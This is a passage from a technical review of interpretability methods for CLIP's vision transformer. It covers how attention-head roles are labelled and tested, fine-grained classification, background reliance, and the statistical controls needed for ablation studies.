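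The sorting may exaggerate the effect of the animal's size. Suppose a picture has 100 patches and the heatmap highlights 30 of them, including the whole animal. If the animal covers 20 patches, the intersection over union is 20/30 = 0.67 with the foreground and 10/100 = 0.10 with the background. If the animal covers only five, the figures are 5/30 = 0.17 and 25/100 = 0.25, and the error is classed as background-driven even though the heatmap still includes the whole animal.

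Such coarse heatmaps are likely for the smallest objects. Agarwal and colleagues enlarged the canvas by up to eight times. If they enlarged both width and height eightfold, the original picture covers about three of a ViT-B/16's 196 patches. An average cluster contains 28 patches, so the one with the object would probably include much of its surroundings. A ViT-B/32 has even fewer patches, so its higher share of background-driven errors may partly reflect coarser heatmaps. Agarwal and colleagues instead conclude that smaller patches make models rely less on the background.

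Other evidence suggests that at least part of the size effect is real. *Corner Cases* (2025) studied models trained on ImageNet labels, not CLIP. It erased the objects, filled in the gaps and measured how often the models still named the right class. The models were right more often for classes whose objects are usually small and off-centre, so they had learned to rely more on the surroundings for those classes. For bird photographs, this suggests checking distant birds and close-ups separately, because a model could rely on the background to identify a species in one and not in the other.

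### Similar classes in COVAR

COVAR includes few classes that are hard to tell apart. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-4o help choose the 33 classes and told it to avoid redundancy, such as many dog breeds or bird species. The six birds on the list include a vulture, a black swan and a hen, which look very different.

CLIP could still confuse similar classes because it chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. It labelled one trailer truck a moving van, although moving vans are not among the 33 classes. The fine-grained errors are real confusions, but COVAR does not show them in both directions. If CLIP labels a trailer truck a moving van on every background, it may simply favour that label. Pictures of moving vans on the same 20 backgrounds would show whether it can tell the two apart.

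Dividing classes into similar and different ones would also be less useful on CUB or FGVC-Aircraft, because GPT-4o would have to judge from names alone whether two species or variants look alike.

### The comparison with TextSpan

Agarwal and colleagues also compared CCI with what they call TextSpan on misclassified Waterbirds pictures. The mean attention on the background was 0.1639 for CCI and 0.0423 for TextSpan. They take this as evidence that CCI better diagnoses reliance on backgrounds.

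But TextSpan produces lists of texts, not heatmaps, so the comparison was presumably with the heatmap of patch contributions that Gandelsman and colleagues used to separate objects from backgrounds. They subtract the average heatmap over the ImageNet class descriptions to remove what is common to all classes. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether labels such as "location" or "colour" are accurate.

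A heatmap can put more weight on the background without being more accurate. If a bird covers a fifth of the picture, a uniform heatmap puts 80% of its weight on the background, whether or not CLIP was right and whether or not the background affected its prediction. The two methods may also differ in scale, since one is based on drops in similarity after masking and the other on dot products with the class text.

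CCI may still find background effects that the heatmap from Gandelsman and colleagues misses. Their heatmap includes only direct effects, so it leaves out background information that reaches the class token through other patches. Waterbirds would allow a fair test, because researchers can paste the same bird onto a different scene and see which heatmap better predicts whether CLIP's answer changes.

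### Cues in the background and cues on the object

Masking the background can remove a misleading cue only if the background contains one. Zawish and Davy (2026) tested this with OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*. They divided each picture into three clusters of patches, kept the cluster they took to be the object, and blacked out the rest. A second version also dropped half the patches to save computation.

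The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. UrbanCars contains images of cars pasted onto city or country scenes, and CelebA contains portraits in which the misleading cue is the person's gender.

| Dataset | Where the cue is | Unchanged | Background black | Background black, half the patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 50.8 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| UrbanCars | background | 22.8 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
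| CelebA | face | 79.6 | 65.2 | 64.7 |

Masking removed the misleading cue on the first two datasets and accuracy rose, but on CelebA the cue stayed in the picture and accuracy fell. The results with all patches kept show that the masking itself produced nearly all of the effect.

However, the location of the cue does not fully explain the loss on CelebA. When Zawish and Davy used a greyscale fill instead of black, worst-group accuracy was 5.9% higher in relative terms than the unchanged model's in that run, whereas with black it was 17.0% lower. Large black areas may therefore have caused most of the loss. Greyscale helped much less on ImageNet-9, a test with nine broad classes, where masking still halved worst-group accuracy.

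Oxford Pets is the only dataset in the study that consists entirely of similar classes. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst breed, fell from 52.6% to 0.0% when Zawish and Davy masked the background and dropped half the patches. It stayed at 52.6% with another method that dropped half the patches without masking. The masking kept only one of three clusters, so it may have removed parts of the animal as well as the background. The result is a reason to be careful with automatic masks on fine-grained data, but it doesn't show that cats and dogs are recognisable only in their usual surroundings.

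In fine-grained recognition, some misleading cues are on the object itself. An airline's paint scheme may correlate with one aircraft variant in the training data without defining it. Masking the sky or removing a location head doesn't remove this cue. Removing a colour head might reduce the paint's influence, but it could also remove colour differences that help CLIP recognise other objects.

The choice of class names also affects how much the background can mislead the model. Rubinstein and colleagues had a ViT-L/14 classify Waterbirds images into the 200 CUB species, and counted an answer as correct if the species belonged to the right broad class. Worst-group accuracy was 83.6% with the original backgrounds and 96.0% with the backgrounds removed. On UrbanCars, where they used the car names from Stanford Cars, worst-group accuracy was 87.2% before any masking, compared with 22.8% in Zawish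 and Davy's study.

Different weights probably don't explain most of this difference. Zawish and Davy also tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and with half the patches dropped but no masking, its worst-group accuracy was only 52% on Waterbirds and 31% on UrbanCars. They appear to have used the broad class names, and a phrase such as "country car" describes the scene as much as the car. The name of a species or car model describes the object more specifically, so the background is less likely to mislead CLIP. But Rubinstein and colleagues did not count mistakes within a broad class, so their results do not show how often the background made CLIP choose the wrong species.

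## Using head roles to adapt a fine-grained classifier

A classifier for flowers or car models often starts from CLIP and learns from a few labelled pictures per class. Head roles could also guide this training by determining which heads it may influence. *DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea.

DeAR is a form of prompt learning, which leaves CLIP's weights fixed and trains a few extra vectors, called tokens, that pass through an encoder with the ordinary input. Prompt learning often improves accuracy on the classes in the training data but lowers it on other classes. For example, CoOp, an early method that adds tokens to the text encoder, raises accuracy on the flower classes it was trained on from 72.1% to 97.6%, but lowers accuracy on the other flower classes from 77.8% to 59.7%. DeAR tries to avoid this loss by keeping new information away from the heads it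 classifies as general.

### Sorting heads by Concept Entropy

To assign roles, Ma and colleagues

1. ran TextSpan on the heads in the last four layers of a ViT-B/16
2. converted the texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and grouped similar ones, which gave 12 groups, such as location, animals and emotion
3. calculated what share of each head's texts was closest to each group
4. computed the entropy of these shares.

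If p_j is the share of texts in group j, the Concept Entropy of a head is

H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

A head with nine colour texts and one texture text has an entropy of 0.47. If its ten texts were spread evenly over five groups, the entropy would be 2.32. Heads with low entropy count as attribute heads, those with high entropy as generalisation heads, and those in between as mixed heads. DeAR uses only five of the 12 groups (colour, shape, texture, object and location) as attributes. It treats heads that specialise in other properties, such as numbers, like generalisation heads.

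Like the Concept Consistency Score, this measure uses only the texts. A head that responds to wing bars could get a varied list of texts simply because TextSpan's pool has none about wing bars. DeAR would then shield this head from training on birds, although it may be one of the most useful heads to adapt.

### How the roles restrict training

DeAR adds five trained tokens, one per attribute, to the image encoder from the ninth of its 12 layers onward. It uses a mask to set selected attention weights to zero.

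| Type of head | What the mask allows |
|---|---|
| Attribute head, such as a colour head | Every token can attend to the picture and the colour token, but not to the other four attribute tokens |
| Generalisation head, or specialist in another property | The picture's tokens and the attribute tokens cannot attend to each other |
| Mixed head | Every token can attend to every other token |

The mask only partly isolates the generalisation heads, because it blocks only direct attention to the new tokens. In a colour head, the class token can still pick up information from the trained colour token, and generalisation heads in the next layer then receive this altered class token.

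After the last layer, DeAR compares the class token and the five attribute tokens with the class texts, then adds up the six sets of scores using learned weights. The training objective rewards correct answers, keeps the class token and the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP, and favours a high weight for the class token. It does not require the colour token to represent colour. As a visual check, Ma and colleagues used each attribute token separately to retrieve ImageNet pictures, but these examples do not measure what the tokens contribute to classification.

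### DeAR's accuracy on similar classes

In the main test, the model trains on 16 pictures of each "base" class and is then tested on those classes and on "novel" classes from the same dataset. The table compares DeAR with unchanged CLIP, with MMRL, which also adds trained tokens, and with PromptKD, which trains by imitating another model. Each cell gives percent accuracy on base and novel classes.

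| Method | Oxford Pets | Stanford Cars | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 91.2 / 98.0 | 63.4 / 74.9 | 72.1 / 77.8 |
| MMRL | 95.9 / 97.6 | 81.3 / 75.1 | 99.0 / 77.3 |
| PromptKD | 93.4 / 97.4 | 80.5 / 81.8 | 98.7 / 81.9 |
| DeAR | 97.3 / 97.5 | 82.0 / 75.2 | 99.0 / 78.5 |

DeAR learns the base classes well and roughly keeps CLIP's original accuracy on novel ones. On novel classes, it beats MMRL by an average of 2.6 points across 11 datasets, but by only 0.1 points on Cars and 1.2 on Flowers102, and it is slightly behind on Pets. PromptKD is more accurate than DeAR on the novel classes of Cars and Flowers102. Small differences on Pets may not be reliable, because the published averages of base and novel accuracy do not match the separate figures for either DeAR or unchanged CLIP.

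Another test applies models trained on ImageNet to other datasets. DeAR scores 26.5% on FGVC-Aircraft (MMRL scores 26.3%), 66.7% on Cars (66.1%), 73.8% on Flowers102 (72.8%) and 91.2% on Pets (91.4%). DeAR uses only the class token for these datasets, not the scores from its attribute tokens, so the test does not show whether a colour or shape token helps classify aircraft.

### Why better accuracy does not confirm the roles

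Ma and colleagues tested the role-based mask by replacing it with two uniform masks. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the 11 datasets.

| Model | Base classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Every late head isolated | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| No head isolated | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Role-based mask | 85.9 | 79.7 |

Isolating some heads and leaving others open works better overall than either uniform mask. But the comparison doesn't include randomly assigned roles, and a random choice of heads might work just as well. DeAR's accuracy therefore does not confirm that its colour heads deal with colour or that its generalisation heads are general. Researchers could test this by shuffling the roles among the heads in each layer, keeping the number of each type the same, and training again.

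Much of DeAR's improvement does not depend on the head roles. When every late head is isolated, the attribute tokens receive no information from the image, so their scores are the same for every image. Accuracy on base classes is still 12 points higher than in unchanged CLIP, which is most of DeAR's total gain of 16.6 points. These 12 points must come mainly from the trained tokens in the text encoder.

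The role-based mask alone did not improve accuracy on novel classes either. When the model was trained with the mask and only the ordinary classification objective, novel accuracy was 74.2%, the same as in unchanged CLIP. Adding the terms that keep the vectors close to those of the original CLIP raised it to 78.5%.

### Reading a head from its weights

SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), the method in *From Weights to Concepts*, describes parts of a head from its weights. Singular value decomposition splits the head's matrix into pairs of directions. For an input vector x, the head produces

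output = Σ_i σ_i (x · u_i) v_i

Here u_i is a direction the head reads, v_i is the direction it writes, and the singular value σ_i is the strength of the connection between them. For example, if x · u_i is 0.5 and σ_i is 4, the head writes 2 along v_i. Halving σ_i would halve this contribution and leave the others unchanged.

A head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs. SITH describes each written direction as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights, chosen from the 1.35 million in ConceptNet, a public database of words and phrases. It picks one concept at a time with an algorithm called COMP. If r is the part of the direction not yet explained and S is the set of concepts already chosen, the score of a candidate with text vector g is

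score(g) = r · g + (λ / |S|) Σ_{s in S} g · s

The first term favours concepts that explain what is left, and the second favours concepts similar to those already on the list. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the list contains "red". "Scarlet" has a dot product of 0.30 with r and 0.8 with "red", while "telephone" has 0.32 with r and 0.2 with "red". "Scarlet" scores 0.54 and "telephone" 0.38, so COMP chooses "scarlet" although it explains slightly less.

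Favoring similar concepts makes the descriptions easier to read, but it weakens coherence as evidence because a list can look coherent partly as a result of how the algorithm selects concepts. When *From Weights to Concepts* used a standard algorithm without the term that favors similar concepts, the lists reproduced the directions more closely but were less coherent.

Another difficulty is that the sign of a direction is arbitrary, because reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the head's output unchanged. COMP uses only positive weights, so it describes just one end of the direction. A label such as "red" may therefore leave out information at the opposite end.

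SITH supports several of TextSpan's labels without using ImageNet pictures. The five strongest directions in head 8 of layer 23, which TextSpan links to colours, are also about colours. SITH matches the strongest direction in head 2 of layer 22, the "locations" head, to "outdoor concert" and "park near mall entrance". The two methods are not fully independent, since both rely on CLIP's text encoder. SITH also uses some image data, because it corrects for an offset between CLIP's image and text vectors with the average vector of a large set of web images.

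The descriptions preserve information about similar classes, at least in the last layer. Replacing all the directions that layer writes with their reconstructions from the descriptions had little effect on accuracy on Pets, Cars and Flowers102. But the other 23 layers were unchanged and could have supplied much of the same information.

### Strengthening useful directions

SITH can edit part of a head by changing its singular values. On Waterbirds, zeroing the singular values of background-related directions raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Removing whole location heads raised it to 68.0%. The roles therefore mattered for this task, but editing parts of heads was only slightly better than removing whole heads.

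For fine-grained classification, the method strengthens relevant directions and weakens the rest. It first describes the class names with related concepts, leaving out the class names themselves. Each direction gets a relevance score R based on how similar its own concepts are to these. The new singular value is

σ′ = max(0.8, R + τ) σ

where τ is a constant. A direction can lose at most 20% of its strength. The edit uses no labelled pictures, unlike ResiDual, which learns its weights from them. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

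| Dataset | Unchanged | Random scaling | SITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| DTD | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

These results have an advantage over DeAR's as evidence for the roles because they include a control with random scaling. SITH beats both the unchanged model and the control on all three datasets, so its descriptions seem to contain some useful information about the classes. But a gain of 0.3 points on the standard aircraft test set of 3,333 pictures is only about ten more correct answers.

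One reason to expect only small gains is that similarity to the class names identifies directions related to flowers or aircraft in general. A direction for "flower" may be relevant to all 102 flower classes without helping to separate any two of them.

### Changes in what heads write

Roles found in the original CLIP are useful for guiding or explaining training only if the heads keep them. *From Weights to Concepts* tests whether they do by fine-tuning a ViT-L/14 on Flowers102, Pets and CUB. One version trains the full matrices that determine what the heads in the last four layers output. The other uses LoRA, which trains only a small, restricted change to the weights.

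The study compared the written directions before and after training, using a version of the similarity measure that Basile and colleagues used across datasets. The directions remained very similar in all cases. The study then decomposed the change in each matrix and used COMP to describe the resulting directions. GPT-5-mini judged most of the descriptions relevant to the training data. They included "camelia flower" for Flowers102, "english bulldog" for Pets, and "black catbird" and "chiffchaff" for CUB.

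*From Weights to Concepts* concludes that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing directions instead of creating new ones. The results fit this interpretation but do not prove it, because the measure stays high both when training changes the strengths of the directions without changing their order and when training changes almost nothing. As in the comparison across datasets, the measure can also miss a small new direction that separates two species.

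GPT-5-mini judged only whether the concepts were about birds, so the bird names show that the changes relate to the training data, but not that each direction separates the species associated with it. The experiment also kept most of the encoder fixed, including the matrices that set the attention weights, so it could not show whether training more of the encoder would shift the heads' attention to other parts of the image.

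### Changes in where heads attend

Attention does change when the whole encoder is fine-tuned. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, training OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on Pets and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. It tests each method at four learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and uses five random seeds per setting, for 80 runs in total.

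Xia measured the entropy of the class token's attention over the patches. This entropy is high when the token attends to many patches about equally and low when it attends mostly to a few. It differs from Concept Entropy, which describes how a head's texts are spread over topics.

Full fine-tuning on Pets lowered the average entropy by 1.6% to 3.6%, depending on the learning rate. With LoRA, the decrease ranged from almost zero to 0.8%. The last layer changed far more. At the highest learning rate, its entropy fell by 20.3% with full fine-tuning and 11.5% with LoRA. The heads that researchers most often label are therefore among those whose attention changes most.

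Whether attention broadened or narrowed depended on the dataset. On EuroSAT, LoRA slightly broadened attention at every learning rate, while full fine-tuning broadened it at the lowest rate and narrowed it by 4.0% at the highest.

The study also tested whether the models could still classify CIFAR-100 images without being trained on them. Unchanged CLIP scored 60.2%. The next table shows the learning rate at which each method did best on Pets, with accuracies in percent.

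| Method | Learning rate | Pets | CIFAR-100, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 91.2 | 5.0 |
| LoRA | 0.00005 | 91.9 | 51.9 |

LoRA can thus learn the breeds about as well while preserving most of CLIP's general ability, but it needs a high enough learning rate. At the lowest of the four rates, it reached only 19.1% on Pets, so averaging over all four makes it look worse at learning breeds than it is.

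On Pets, runs with broader attention tended to keep more of their accuracy on CIFAR-100 (correlation of 0.90). Xia treats attention as a description of the change, not its cause. A higher learning rate could both narrow attention and damage general ability.

These results are consistent with those of *From Weights to Concepts*. A head can keep writing in the same directions but attend to different patches, and so contribute different information to the class token. The entropy of its attention can also stay the same after such a change, for example if the head moves its attention from four patches of grass to four patches of a cat's face.

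The collapse on CIFAR-100 also suggests that heads may be hard to relabel after full fine-tuning. TextSpan, like zero-shot classification, depends on the match between image and text vectors. When full fine-tuning destroys this match, the texts that best fit a head may no longer describe it well, even if the head still carries useful visual information.

### Removing heads without naming their roles

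A method that makes no claim about what each head represents is a useful comparison, because it shows how much accuracy can improve without knowing the heads' roles. Lin and colleagues weakened each of the 144 heads of a Chinese version of CLIP ViT-B in turn and measured how well the model found the picture that matched a caption. They used mean recall, which averages how often the right picture ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten.

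In retrieval rather than classification, weakening only head 6 of layer 11 raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. This was the best of 144 results, measured on the same pictures used to choose the head. A better test of generalisation combined all the heads whose individual removal had helped, and mean recall on separate test pictures rose from 81.1% to 82.6%.

Lin and colleagues then searched for the best combination of heads. One version of their method learns how much to weaken each head. The other uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising lists of heads and keeps those that best separate the right picture from similar wrong ones. It typically weakened 30% to 40% of all heads, many of them in early layers that TextSpan studies usually leave unlabelled.

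For classification, they added 500 ImageNet training images, paired with standard zero-shot prompts, to the search data. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.2% in ViT-B, 72.6% to 74.1% in ViT-L, and 76.2% to 77.3% in ViT-H. These gains are at least as large as those from SITH's edits on Flowers102 and FGVC-Aircraft, although the datasets differ and SITH uses no images from the task. An improvement of about one point is therefore not enough to show that a method has identified the right roles.

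### Details that remain in the patch tokens

All these methods may miss information that never reaches the class token. Ali and colleagues argue that small details don't reach it and remain in the vectors of individual patches. They give the example of the Gulfstream V, an aircraft with six windows in a row instead of the Gulfstream IV's five. In one photograph, the class token attends broadly to the fuselage and wing, while their method, microCLIP, focuses on the windows.

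MicroCLIP creates a second image vector from the patches. It separates the patches into two groups by similarity and keeps the group that stands out more. The average of these patches then guides attention to useful details across the picture. Each class's final score is the average of its scores from the class token and the new vector. MicroCLIP trains on unlabelled pictures, using the model's own predictions and class descriptions written by a language model.

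The table gives accuracy for ViT-B/32, in percent.

| Dataset | Unchanged CLIP | microCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.7 | 65.8 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 19.5 | 22.7 |
| Flowers102 | 66.4 | 75.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.5 | 90.2 |

Much of this gain comes from the training and the class descriptions. The fairest test of the patch tokens compares microCLIP with similarly trained versions that use only the class token. Over six datasets, microCLIP averaged 64.3% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for the best of these versions. On aircraft, the class token alone reached 22.0%, so the patches added less than one point.

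How the method uses the patches also matters. When microCLIP averaged all patches to form the second vector, average accuracy was 62.3%, only slightly above the result with the class token alone. The patches therefore contain useful detail, but a plain average largely hides it. The benefit of using patches also depends on the dataset. Flowers and textures often fill the whole picture, and another method scored 77.7% on Flowers102 using only the class token when Ali and colleagues gave it the same class descriptions.

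This evidence suggests that TextSpan's head labels are incomplete. TextSpan analyses what a head writes into the class token, but the head also writes into every patch token. In the last layer of ordinary CLIP, this patch output cannot affect the image vector, so an explanation of a zero-shot answer can correctly leave it out. In earlier layers, the patch output can affect the answer if a later head passes it on to the class token.

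The gap matters more for adapted classifiers that use other tokens. DeAR assigns roles based on the class token, then uses the same heads to pass information from the patches to its attribute tokens. A head applies the same matrix to every token, but its attention weights vary by token, so a "colour" head may gather different information for an attribute token than for the class token. SITH's written directions apply to all tokens, but we can't tell from the model's weights alone which directions a particular bird or aircraft activates. Running TextSpan on the heads' outputs at patches showing a wing bar or a row of windows would test whether the labels still fit there.

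## Controls that a claimed role has to pass

A full test of one colour head, head 11 of layer 22 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, could go like this on CUB:

1. Write down the label, and which pairs of species it should affect, before looking at any results on birds.
2. Add phrases about birds, such as "a bird with yellow legs", to TextSpan's pool and run it on bird photographs.
3. Measure how much the head adds to the margins between similar species.
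4. Mean-ablate the head and classify the photographs again.
5. Do the same with random heads from the same layer.
6. Report accuracy for each species as well as on average.
7. Repeat the measurements on photographs that played no part in the earlier steps.

If a head is correctly labelled as a colour head, removing it should reduce accuracy more on pairs that differ mainly in colour than on pairs that differ mainly in shape.

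### Fixing the label and adding texts

A researcher who picks the label after seeing the results can make almost any outcome fit. For example, they could call a head a "seaside" head if accuracy falls on gulls or a "beak" head if it falls on finches. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) avoided this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a study of language models. They used only the models' weights to list the components to test, and did not revise the list after the first intervention.

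*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) is the closest example of adding texts for a particular domain. Yasser and colleagues looked for heads that encode gender or age in a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. They added 42 occupations and six demographic groups to TextSpan's 3,497 general descriptions, so a demographic text could reach the top of a head's list only by explaining more variance than thousands of others. The texts for head 4 of layer 23 included "A photo of a woman" and "Gender male".

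Adding hundreds of bird phrases also makes it more likely that one of them tops a list by chance. Adding as many car phrases would show how often that happens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the more general check of applying the same method to models with random weights and counting how often the result looks as good. For TextSpan, this would show how many heads in an untrained encoder get a list that fits "colours".

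### Contributions to the margin between two species

Let t₁ and t₂ be the text vectors of two species, and c̄₁ and c̄₂ the head's average contributions on photographs of each. On average over the two species, the head adds

D = ½ (c̄₁ − c̄₂) · (t₁ − t₂)

to the margin of the right answer. Using both species matters. Suppose the head adds 0.6 to the first species' lead over the second on photographs of the first, and 0.4 on photographs of the second. The first figure alone makes the head look very useful. But D is only ½ (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, because most of the output favours the first species whatever the photograph shows.

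For a colour head, D should be larger for pairs of species that differ in colour than for pairs that differ in shape. If D is near zero for every pair, the head contributes almost nothing directly to zero-shot decisions between them. Its output may still separate the species along a direction not captured by the class texts, which a linear classifier trained on that output could detect.

### Random heads from the same layers

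Yasser and colleagues removed four heads that they had linked to gender, two from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23. For comparison, they removed random heads with the same number from each layer, and repeated this ten times. They measured bias with Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (N (min(G, K) − 1)) )

Here χ² measures how far the predictions for the groups are from what they would be if they did not depend on group, N is the number of photographs, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted classes. V is 0 if CLIP's predictions follow the same distribution for men and women, and it cannot exceed 1. The table shows the average V over occupations with a significant gender difference.

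| Heads removed | Accuracy, % | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| Four selected heads | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Four random heads, average and standard deviation | 64.16 ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

The drop in V is small, but it is more than nine times the standard deviation across the random sets. Depth does not explain the drop, since the random sets came from the same layers. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence, at about two standard deviations above the random average.

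The comparison still gives the selected heads an unfair advantage. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of selection thresholds and kept the pair whose heads gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy, measuring both on the same photographs they used for the final result. They ran no such search for the random sets. They acknowledge the risk of circularity. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and testing on the other half would remove it.

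Ten draws are also few. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, rank a selected set of heads among R random sets. If b of the random sets do at least as well, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

A set that beats all its rivals gets p = 0.09 with ten draws, 0.048 with 20 and 0.004 with 250.

Their experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, show that comparison with a single random set of heads can be misleading. They forced 100 heads at a time to attend either to the part of a picture that held the right answer or to a part that held a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. For random sets from the same layers, this difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 sets they had selected by attention did significantly better than the random sets.

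The problem is worse for a single head. ViT-L/14 has only 15 other heads in the same layer to compare it with, so p cannot fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. Comparing it with all 63 other heads in the last four layers lowers the limit to 0.016, but that comparison no longer controls for depth.

Another control keeps the component but scrambles its contribution. Mean ablation shifts the model's internal vector. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) applied a shift of the same size at the same place, but with its entries shuffled. They can repeat this with any number of shuffles.

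The tests covered whole blocks of image classifiers other than CLIP. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another type of layer, real and shuffled removals reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount (the 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points). Most of the damage therefore came from disturbing the model at that place, regardless of what information the block had supplied. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real removal did significantly more damage than the shuffled one in five of 12 layers, and less in two. For a CLIP head, shuffling the 64 numbers inside the head would make sense, because shuffling its final contribution would create directions that the head cannot produce.

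### Doctors, nurses and similar species

The clearest evidence for the gender label comes from a single class, doctors. The unchanged model recognised 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female doctors, and it misclassified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. Without the four heads, it recognised 38.3% of the men and 29.6% of the women. We would expect this pattern if the gender label is correct, but the overall accuracy of 64.72% doesn't show it.

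Removing head 4 of layer 23 alone reduced V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237, and removing all four heads reduced it to 0.212. But removing all four also lowered accuracy on photographs of nurses by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat the removal as a diagnosis, not as a way to make CLIP fair. Similarly, removing a head could raise accuracy on one sparrow species and lower it equally on another, leaving the average unchanged.

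The result for the three heads linked to age was much weaker. Average V for age fell only from 0.224 to 0.222, and V for guards, the occupation with the largest age difference, rose from 0.238 to 0.247. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age information is spread over more heads. The guard result is uncertain because the data include only 29 older guards.

### The statistics of paired predictions

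CLIP classifies the same photographs before and after a removal, so only those whose result changes tell the two conditions apart. If b photographs become wrong and c become right, the McNemar test, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) describe it in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the removal were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. The table gives invented counts for the 5,794 test photographs in CUB and the 5,926 hard photographs in CounterAnimal, and it omits the sign of z.

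| Photographs | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in accuracy, points | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,794 | 200 | 142 | −1.0 | 3.1 |
| 5,794 | 600 | 542 | −1.0 | 1.7 |
| 5,926 | 12 | 24 | +0.2 | 2.0 |
| 5,926 | 44 | 56 | +0.2 | 1.2 |

Whether a one-point loss is convincing therefore depends on how many predictions changed. Locate-Then-Correct's gain of 0.2 points on CounterAnimal with ViT-L/14, or about 12 photographs, reaches 1.96 only if at most (12/1.96)² ≈ 37 predictions, or 0.6% of the photographs, switched between right and wrong. That number can't be calculated from the published accuracies, so anyone who reports a small gain should also report how many predictions became right and how many became wrong.

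CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so one photograph changes a species' accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. When few predictions change, Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of McNemar's test because the usual exact version is too cautious. The mid-p version kept the false positive rate below 5% in all 9,595 situations they examined. If n predictions switch between right and wrong, all in the same direction, the mid-p value is 1/2ⁿ. Five newly wrong photographs and no newly right ones give 0.03, so a species' accuracy has to fall by at least 17 points for the drop to be significant.

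Testing all 200 species this way could produce about ten false positives. The Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of tests, requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/200, or 0.00025. Reaching that threshold takes a loss of 12 photographs, or 41 points. Pooling the species into groups before the test makes more sense, with one group for species that differ from their closest relative in colour and another for those that differ in shape, for example. Results for single species can then be reported as description.

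A large z in the McNemar test shows that removing the colour head changed accuracy by more than the choice of photographs would explain. Removing a neighbouring head might have changed accuracy just as much, so a claim about the colour head's role also needs a comparison with the effects of removing randomly chosen heads.

A claimed role also has to be tested on photographs that weren't used to find it, since the best of many heads will look good on the data used to select it. Liu and colleagues handled this well when they chose the threshold at which their method suppresses a letter-reading head. They tried seven values on half of a set of edited pictures and reported results on held-out data. With CUB, researchers could make every choice using the training photographs and evaluate on the test set once.

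### When removing a head changes nothing

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that attends to text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays. Their model is a ViT-Base/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a large set of labelled photographs. Unlike CLIP, it has no text encoder, so TextSpan labels do not apply to it directly.

The head attended mainly to the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner with matching texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77. They then removed the head from a classifier fine-tuned on chest X-rays, first alone and later together with two other suspected heads. The table gives the share of predictions that changed.

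| Heads removed | 123 images with attention to the corner | 77 other images | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Removing the three heads did not affect the suspect images more than the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, so the classifier can do without these three. That could be right, but the classifier may not use the corner text at all. Painting over the text and classifying the images again would settle this, but they measured only how the painting affected attention. They also found the heads in the general model but removed them from classifiers that other people had fine-tuned, where the heads may matter less.

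The sample is also small. By a standard calculation, the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 6 points either way for one head and 9 points for three heads. There was no comparison with random heads, so it is unclear whether changing 5% of predictions is a lot for this classifier.

Redundancy can hide a real effect. Suppose CLIP misclassifies an image of a landbird on a lake, and two heads each push the model towards the wrong answer. CLIP classifies the image correctly when the total margin is positive.

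| Heads removed | Evidence from the bird | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| A | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A and B | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

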